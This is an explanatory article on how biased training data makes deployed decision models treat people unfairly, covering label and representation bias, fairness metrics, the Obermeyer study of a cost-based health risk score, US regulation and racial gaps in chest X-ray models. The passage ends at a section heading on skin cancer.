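# Dataset bias and the people harmed by deployed AI systems

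## How biased data makes a model treat people unfairly

Dataset bias is a systematic gap between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the people or quantity the data should represent. It matters most where institutions use these models to make decisions about individuals, such as which patients get extra care, which defendants wait for trial in jail, whose job application a recruiter reads, and whose benefit claim an official investigates. Many of these models are simple statistical ones, though employers now use language models for some of the same work. All of them use records of past cases to link what an institution knew about each person with what happened later, then apply that link to new people. Faults in the records therefore affect people who had no part in making them.

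In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted the biases of computer systems by origin, as Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system. Friedman and Nissenbaum counted a systematic error as bias only if the outcome was unfair to someone, so a clock that runs five minutes fast for everybody is wrong but not biased in their sense.

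### From old records to a new decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the process with a lender that wants to automate loan approvals. The lender's team first chooses whose records to use, perhaps those of everyone in the state who has applied for a loan before. It collects each person's income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards as features, the facts the model can use to make its prediction. It also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan. With 1,000 records, the team might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model and hold back 300 for a final test.

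Training adjusts a model's settings to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels, commonly by minimising the sum of squared errors over all the training records. Suppose the label is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. A score of 0.2 then gives an error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 for someone who defaulted, but only 0.2² = 0.04 for someone who repaid. If ten borrowers have identical features and three of them defaulted, the single score *s* that minimises 3(1 − *s*)² + 7*s*² is 0.3, the share who defaulted. In general, the best possible score under squared error is the frequency of the outcome among people with the same features, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

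A fitted credit model's score estimates how often the recorded label occurred among people in the data who resemble the applicant, rather than measuring creditworthiness itself. A fault in the label or in how those people were selected therefore distorts the score.

Someone still has to turn the score into a decision, usually by setting a threshold above which the system flags an applicant as too risky. If wrongly refusing a good borrower costs the lender as much as lending to a bad one, the threshold should be 0.5. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a wrong refusal, the threshold should be 0.2, because at that score the expected cost of refusing, 0.8 × 1, equals the expected cost of lending, 0.2 × 4. Applicants would weigh these errors differently, because they fear being refused when they don't deserve it. After the system applies the threshold, a loan officer may also read the result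 and decide whether to follow it.

### Where the bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag trace harm to seven sources along this path, from the state of the world to the way people use the finished system. Several of these sources concern the data. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, still uses most of their categories.

Historical bias remains even when data is complete and accurate. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag (2019) asked in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that figure. Results with one woman in twenty would be accurate but would also reinforce the idea that the job belongs to men. Google changed its results to show more women. Better data could not have settled whether it should, because the question was whether search results should reproduce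 an inequality that the data already recorded accurately.

Representation bias arises when some groups appear too rarely in the data, or in too narrow a range of examples, for the model to learn them well. A dataset collected through a smartphone app will underrepresent older and poorer people because they are less likely to own a smartphone. Even a representative sample can have too few examples of a group. If 5% of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, a representative sample also has only 5%, and the model has little data from which to learn how pregnancy affects health. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 45% of the images came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it were significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the photograph came from Pakistan or India.

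Label bias occurs when the labels in a dataset's outcome column measure the intended outcome more accurately for some groups than for others. Builders cannot record qualities like diligence or criminality directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they want. Suresh and Guttag, who call the problem measurement bias and extend it to features, give the example of factories that judge workers by the number of errors their supervisors count. If workers at two sites both spoil ten items in every hundred, but supervisors inspect 30% of the items at one site and 60% at the other, the records will show three errors per hundred at the first site and six at the second. Collecting more records would not correct this false two-to-one ratio, although it would average out random counting errors.

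Selective labels are a problem because some outcomes are never observed. A bank does not learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It wants to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of default (Y = 1) given the features X. From its records, it can estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same probability among people whom a human had already approved (D = 1), in the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). The two probabilities differ when the human relied on information outside the file. Suppose a loan officer refused nearly all self-employed applicants and approved only the few whose businesses she knew well, and those few repaid. A model trained on her files will treat self-employed applicants in general as safe.

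The bank's own test also covers only approved borrowers, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, so it is unlikely to catch the mistake. Once the model decides whom to approve, only the applicants it accepts produce new labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation, which can start a feedback loop.

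Developers often test a model on a benchmark, a shared set of test data, which can miss any of these faults if it has the same gaps as the training data. Images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience, a common benchmark for facial analysis, and 4.4% of another, IJB-A. A program could misclassify every image of a dark-skinned woman in Adience and still score above 92%.

Even when the benchmark is sound, a high average accuracy can hide poor performance on a smaller group. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of 900 people in one group and 30% of 100 people in another. It makes 45 errors in the first group and 30 in the second, so its overall accuracy is 92.5%, but its error rate is six times as high for the smaller group. Training that counts all errors equally can widen this gap. It would favor a change that removed 25 errors from the larger group and added 15 to the smaller one, because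 overall accuracy would rise to 93.5%, even though the model would then be wrong about 45% of the smaller group.

Distribution shift happens when the people or conditions in deployment differ from those in the training data. Data that represents Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and Boston records from thirty years ago no longer represent the city.

These distinctions matter because the faults need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker's model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, rates women as less suitable. He adds more women too, but his model doesn't improve because the new ratings are as prejudiced as the old ones. The same reasoning applies to real systems, where more data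 fixes a shortage of people from a group but doesn't fix a biased measure. Faults can also arise outside the data, such as when one model serves groups for whom the same measurement means different things, or when engineers compress a model to save memory and it first loses what it had learned about rare cases. How much of the unfairness comes from the data is disputed.

### Why deleting race or sex does not remove it

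Removing race or sex from a model's features, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, usually fails to prevent discrimination because other features carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) called this redundant encoding. Redlining is the classic case. Lenders used addresses to deny or limit credit to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour.

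Some proxies are strong on their own. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) gives the example of a statistical method that predicts race from a surname and a location. In languages with grammatical gender, the nouns and adjectives in a job application can reveal the applicant's sex. More often, the information is spread across many weak signals. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such signal is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them.

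Features that are each only weakly linked to sex can together reveal it. If 55% of women and 45% of men have a feature, a guess based on that feature alone is right 55% of the time. A majority vote across 101 such features, assuming they are independent, is right about 84% of the time, and with 401 features it is right about 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice. A model can use this information without guessing anyone's sex as a separate step, by putting weight on the features that reveal it. Minimising error will produce those weights wherever sex helps to predict the label.

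*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) tested the effect of removing the gender column from a census dataset used to train several standard algorithms to predict income. Removing it hardly changed the accuracy or the disparity between predictions for men and women. This is only one dataset, and the result depends on how much the other columns reveal about gender. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede that a model may have little to infer sex from if someone has chosen a short list of features that are nearly independent of it.

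Deleting race and sex from a dataset can do harm even when it keeps that information from the model. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ across ethnic groups and between the sexes, and a model without that information has to interpret everyone's result the same way. An institution that keeps no record of race or sex also cannot check whether its system makes more mistakes about one group than another.

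### Counting mistakes group by group

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so researchers count each type separately. For example, a lender might use a model to score 100 applicants from each of two groups, then lend to all of them to learn who misses payments. The model estimates each applicant's risk of missing payments as either 20% or 60%, and flags those at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
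| Score 60%, flagged, missed payments | 30 | 15 |
| Score 60%, flagged, paid on time | 20 | 10 |
| Score 20%, not flagged, missed payments | 10 | 15 |
| Score 20%, not flagged, paid on time | 40 | 60 |
| Base rate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Missed payments among those scored 60% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
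| Missed payments among those scored 20% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |

The base rate is how common the recorded outcome is within a group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags anyway: 60 people in group A paid on time, and the model had flagged 20 of them. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group, and the last two rows show that this model has it. (Work on hiring often treats selection as the "positive" result, in which case the wrongly rejected candidate becomes a false negative.)

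The lender is right that a score of 60% means the same thing in both groups, but reliable payers in group A are also right that they are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as reliable payers in the other group. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot have both the same meaning and the same rate of wrongful flags in each group. The argument over the COMPAS risk score centered on this conflict.

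All these figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. If missed payments were recorded more diligently in group A, its base rate of 40% partly reflects that diligence, and so does every rate below it. Ferrara (2026) examines a further problem in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. When auditors divide people by race, sex and age together, the groups can be so small that the disparities they flag are often only noise. For example, three errors among ten people give an error rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

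### The person who checks the machine

Many institutions have a person review a model's score before a decision is made, and present that review as a safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, weakens this safeguard. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), participants chose among job candidates with and without recommendations from a racially biased AI. Without recommendations, they showed little bias. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its picks around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Under some conditions, the recommendations swayed even participants who thought them poor or unimportant. The study used a laboratory task with AI-written résumés because real hiring data is almost impossible to get,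 so the 90% figure does not measure how recruiters behave at work. The results still cast doubt on the idea that a human reviewer will catch a biased system.

People also depart from a model's recommendations, some more than others. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for pretrial release, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. As a result, white defendants gained more overall, although black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) uses the case to argue that a model's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people. Narayanan also describes a pattern in which vendors sell a tool as fully automated and, when errors come to light, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

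### The people on the receiving end

A vendor chooses to build an AI system, an employer or agency chooses to buy it, and between them they can change the threshold, retrain the model or drop it. The applicants, patients or defendants it is used on have no say in these decisions. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) observe that AI affects many people without their consent, for instance when they apply to a college or for an apartment. They add that, depending on the application, most Americans probably do not know when they are dealing with AI.

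Knowing this would not help an applicant much, because applicants cannot get the training data and the kinds of unfairness described above show up only across many decisions. Calculating a false positive rate, for example, requires the outcomes of many people, and a refused applicant sees only their own.

Contesting a decision requires an explanation, a route of appeal and somebody with the authority to change the result. Narayanan finds these protections missing especially where automated systems have accused people of welfare fraud, and argues that institutions resist them because they require human staff, which institutions automated in large part to save on. The people who build automated decision systems seldom have to face them. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly to fill retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software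 engineers who design such tests. The usual fairness measures miss this concentration on lower-paid workers because they are applied to one system at a time.

Researchers distinguish allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or opportunity such as a job, a loan, medical care or liberty, from representational harm, in which it stigmatises, stereotypes or misdescribes people. A search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records in searches for African American names causes representational harm even if no lender or employer acts on them. One system can cause both kinds of harm, and it can demean people without treating any group worse than another. Some hiring tools, for example, score applicants on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon on a screen. Narayanan sees the main harm as having to perform for a machine to get work at all, and equal pass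 rates would not fix that. Suresh and Guttag suggest that allocative harm gets most of the attention because it can be measured and more people recognise it as harm.

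## Patients: a risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

One of the best-measured cases of allocative harm comes from a large American academic hospital that used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. Outside researchers can usually study only the outputs of such products, because the companies keep the rest secret. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the score's inputs and predictions, the label it was trained to predict, and the patients' later medical records. They could therefore show that a racial gap existed and trace its cause.

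### The score and the programme

The hospital ran a "high-risk care management" programme for people with complex health needs. Such programmes give patients a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. They are expensive, so health systems want to give places to the patients who will benefit most. That benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between how a patient fares with the programme and how the same patient would have fared without it. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software to find those patients.

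The software was Impact Pro, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Hospitals buy it from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest health insurer in the United States. It takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, and produces a risk score for the following year. It does not use race. At this hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

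The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them in primary care between 2013 and 2015. Many appeared in more than one year, so the data included 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. Everyone had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the findings. About 71% had commercial plans, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

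### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so the team also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, for example, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

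The gap came from the label the company had trained the score to predict, a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In this hospital's data, the difference averaged $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

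In an invented example, Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Ann gets to her appointments easily, and her care costs $3,000 a year for each condition, or $12,000 in all. Beth works shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she misses appointments and rarely sees a specialist. Her care costs $2,000 for each condition, or $8,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank Ann far above Beth. If the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, Ann qualifies with four conditions, while Beth would need six. This can happen even if race is not an input to the model, because last year's bills are.

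Anyone who compared these predictions with the actual bills would find no mistake. The same was true of the real score, which predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The team's test for bias was a form of calibration:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

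Here *R* is the risk score and E[*Y* | *R*] is the average outcome among patients with that score. The score passes when *Y* is next year's cost, because the two sides are roughly equal, but fails when *Y* is the number of chronic conditions, because the two sides differ by one condition at the 97th percentile.

Some other common checks would also have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the patient-years but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so a hospital that compared only selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured them. Their average score was also slightly higher than white patients'. But the score followed costs, and Black patients' costs were only 12% higher than white patients', although they had 58% more chronic conditions on average.

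More records of Black patients would only have let the model learn the spending gap more precisely. Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish why that gap existed. Poorer patients can struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work even when they are insured, and relations with doctors may also matter. In an Oakland trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care on offer than those assigned to a white doctor. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce the gap, whatever its causes.

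### What a different label would change

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the cut-off excluded. They swapped the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

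The study's most quoted result, the 46.5%, is a better measure of the disparity than of what a practical replacement score would achieve. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict, which no hospital could know in advance. It also only replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, and never moved up sicker white patients.

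To test practical replacements, the team trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tried them on the rest. None used race, and they differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions active that year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
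|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients chosen. The group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for less of the total spending than the group chosen by cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending (18.2% against 18.7%), which a care programme has some chance of preventing.

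Doctors had the final say on enrolment and did not do much to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors' judgement is not the only possible explanation.

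Predicting cost was a defensible choice. Hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and sicker people generally cost more to treat. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. But care management works mostly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home, so a patient's total cost is only a rough guide to whether they need it.

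*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping the score and adjusting the selection rates, instead of choosing a new label, can hurt the people the adjustment is meant to help. Its main example is lung cancer screening, which doctors recommend to people whose estimated risk is above 2%. Screening every racial group at the same rate as white people would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2%, for whom the drawbacks of screening probably outweigh the benefits, and turning away Black people with a risk of 2.5%. At Obermeyer's hospital, equal selection rates would have cut the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to about 12%.

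Choosing a better label is also difficult. Some lung cancer models predict the benefit of screening, in years of life saved, rather than the chance of having cancer. But Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, for reasons that include income and where they live, so Coots and colleagues warn that this label may build those disadvantages into the prediction. Diagnoses are an imperfect label too. Coots and colleagues built an illustrative diabetes model using survey data that included a blood test as well as a question about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease. With the question alone, the model could underestimate diabetes in groups that see doctors less often.

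The count of chronic conditions in Obermeyer's study has the same problem, because it came from diagnoses in medical records. If Black patients were more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap was wider than one condition, and a model trained to predict the count would still underestimate their needs somewhat. A model's features can also reflect how much care people use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These indicate that a person uses a lot of health care and are not relevant to predicting strokes.

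Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the features matter when the label is wrong. Obermeyer and others later wrote a guide called the Algorithmic Bias Playbook, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes at length. They report that aiming at the wrong target is by far the more common fault in the algorithms they have examined, and that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its features. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that the choice of features can still matter. It returned to the care management problem, using data from Obermeyer's study to train simple and complex models on future cost, and tested how well each found patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out some features could make the selection both more accurate and fairer. This may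 be because features like Beth's low bills help a model predict her next bill but make her look healthier than she is. A hospital that has only cost data may therefore do better with fewer features, though a better label deals with the problem more directly.

### How far the finding reaches

Later accounts of this study often cite very large numbers. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* called the score an example of tools used on more than 200 million people in the United States. That matches the original article, which cites an industry estimate that commercial risk-prediction tools as a whole are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. Other accounts are less precise. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* refers to disparities in decisions "for tens of millions of patients", and *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public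 Health*, published in 2025, describes a single biased algorithm that drives care for over 70 million people.

None of these figures is a count of people harmed. Most patients' scores are so far from the cut-off that the bias makes no difference to whether they get a place. A score above the cut-off did not guarantee a place either, since 3% of scores were above the 97th percentile but the programme enrolled only 1.3% of the sample. Counting the people harmed would also require knowing how much the missing places would have helped them, which the study did not measure. It included checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' health within the year, because such an effect would have distorted its comparison. The study cites other research that credits these programmes with better outcomes, but its own results concern unequal access to help at one hospital, not the illness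 or deaths that may have followed.

The evidence mostly supports the view of Obermeyer's team that the algorithm is typical of the sector. The bias requires only a cost label and a group that receives less care for the same illness, and neither is unusual. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) reports that care management models trained on a nationally representative survey inherited a similar racial bias, which simple corrections reduced significantly. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, cautions that the Obermeyer result rests on one algorithm at one academic medical centre. It attributes this caution to Obermeyer's team, although the team's article presents the algorithm as typical. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, because they depend on the local spending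 gap and on where a hospital sets its cut-off.

### The company's two responses

After Obermeyer's team finished its analysis and contacted the manufacturer, the company replicated the result on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores (a total of conditions, not patients). The researchers and the company then kept the model's data, features and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

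That was a test on past data. When the article came out in October 2019, the researchers were working unpaid with the company on a better measure of health, which they hoped to include in a future version of the product.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth publicly defended its product, replying that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. That was true but did not answer the complaint, which was about hospitals using predicted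 cost to decide who needed care. The company added that health systems and doctors could address the gaps in care that its product identified, but doctors at the hospital in the study had barely changed the racial make-up of the programme.

### The federal rule on decision tools

A federal rule now deals directly with this kind of tool. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the ban, published new regulations in the Federal Register (2024). One of them, section 92.210, prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*,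 the term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, provided that they support clinical decisions that affect patients. The law firm lists deciding who is eligible for certain care as one of the covered uses, so the rule seems to cover a score like Impact Pro.

The rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify any tools they use that take race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It would have covered the Optum score, which used age and sex. But the score's racial bias came from the label, so a review of the inputs could easily have missed it.

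Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, it was unclear by then how far HHS meant to enforce the rule, because the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down some of its guidance. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out provisions of the 2024 regulations that had expanded the definition of sex discrimination (Tennessee v. Kennedy; HHS, 2026). The other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026), so section 92.210 still applies.

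A change to different regulations may matter more. In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced an end to disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate-impact liability covers neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. The department did not invite public comment before making the change, which took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

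The July rule does not repeal section 92.210, but Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. A company that leaves race out of its model and predicts cost for ordinary business reasons does not intend to discriminate, so any case against its score would rest almost entirely on the score's effect. The department now seems unlikely to bring such a case.

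## Patients: diagnostic systems that miss disease more often in some groups

Diagnostic systems are used before a doctor knows whether someone is ill, unlike the cost-based risk score, which was used to choose among patients whose illnesses doctors had already recorded. Hospitals could use these systems for triage and see patients who look healthy last, so a patient the software wrongly clears may have to wait for treatment. Researchers have studied this risk most closely in chest X-rays because a few hospitals have released very large collections of them.

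### Ill patients whom X-ray models called healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections and on all three combined, which came to 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The images were from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital in California and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The models learned to predict a list of diseases and also "no finding", the label for an image that shows none of them. The team then calculated an underdiagnosis rate for each group:

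P(model predicts "no finding" | records show disease, group)

This is the share of a group's ill patients whom the model calls healthy. (The article treats "no finding" as the positive result, so it calls this a false positive rate.)

In the Boston images, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates at Stanford, but at the NIH hospital men and patients over 80 did. That hospital admits only people whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test included few patients over 80. Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance, and only for patients who had been in intensive care, so the racial findings come from one hospital. The team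 ran research models on stored images and did not follow what happened to patients.

A shortage of examples cannot explain the result for women, who made up 48% of the Boston images, but the labels might. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The team replied that random labelling errors should increase both missed disease and false alarms, whereas the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Labels can also hide a gap between groups. If radiologists overlook disease more often in Black women, more of those who are ill will be labelled healthy, and the model will be scored as correct when it misses their disease too.

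A more serious objection is that illness is more common in some groups than in others. As in the lending example, a calibrated model with one threshold for everyone will usually miss a larger share of ill patients in a group where illness is rarer, and raise fewer false alarms there. The X-ray results for sex and age fit this explanation. Among patients the models had cleared, women were less likely to be ill than men, and younger people less likely than older ones. A "no finding" result was therefore more likely to be correct for a young woman than for an old man, even though a young woman who was ill was more likely to be wrongly cleared.

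Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accept that disease rates differ between groups but still want equal underdiagnosis rates, because an ill patient who is sent home is worse off whatever the statistical reason. That seems right for triage, where missing an illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. A hospital could equalise the rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would then have to know every patient's group, accept more false alarms in some groups, and estimate thresholds for combinations such as young Hispanic women from very few cases.

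### Reading race from an X-ray

The models received only images, not patients' race or sex. They may have relied on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no medical basis. Suppose that disease appears in 60% of older patients' images in a collection and 20% of younger patients' images. A model that can estimate age from an X-ray will reduce its average error if it gives higher scores to patients who look old and lower scores to those who look young. A young patient with faint signs of disease may then score below the threshold, while an older patient with the same signs scores above it.

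AI models can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could see race in an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained such models in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

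The researchers looked for the cue that let models identify race but did not find it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65. Models could still identify race after the researchers had filtered the images until no anatomy was visible, and one ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. Engineers probably could not remove the cue by cropping out a single feature.

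How well AI models can predict race may depend on the type of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were weaker, did not carry over well to other institutions and seemed to rely on characteristics already known to differ between racial groups.

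Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested how well they could predict patients' demographics from the internal features of models trained to detect disease. Models that carried more demographic information also had larger gaps in underdiagnosis between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.81 for sex and race combined, though it fell to 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Some gaps between the youngest and oldest adults reached 30 percentage points. Correlation alone does not show that the models used demographic information to diagnose disease, but the team also found that training methods designed to remove it could close the gaps.

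### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

That success was at the hospital that had supplied the training images. To test whether it would hold elsewhere, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. Some methods gave more weight to groups that were scarce or poorly served, and others penalised a model if its features revealed a patient's group. The team then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

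In Boston, an ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several of the methods closed the gap with little loss of accuracy. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally also more accurate at the other sites, but the same did not hold for fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three others the relationship was positive but weak.

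The change in a gap depends on how much worse the model gets for each group:

new gap = old gap + (change in women's rate − change in men's rate)

A model trained at Stanford had almost identical underdiagnosis rates for women and men there. When the researchers ran it on the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving the women's rate 3.2 points higher than the men's. The hospitals differed in how common each disease was and in the images themselves.

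A hospital therefore cannot rely on a developer's fairness figures from other sites. Yet in 2024, Yang's team noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not require developers to test clinical AI at an outside site. If a developer has data from only one hospital, the results support choosing the model whose features reveal the least about patients' demographics over the one with the smallest fairness gap at that hospital.

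This advice does not always apply. Sex is a cause of some diseases, including breast cancer, and a model should not ignore it when diagnosing them. In the "no finding" task, models with more equal error rates also tended to have less equal calibration.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

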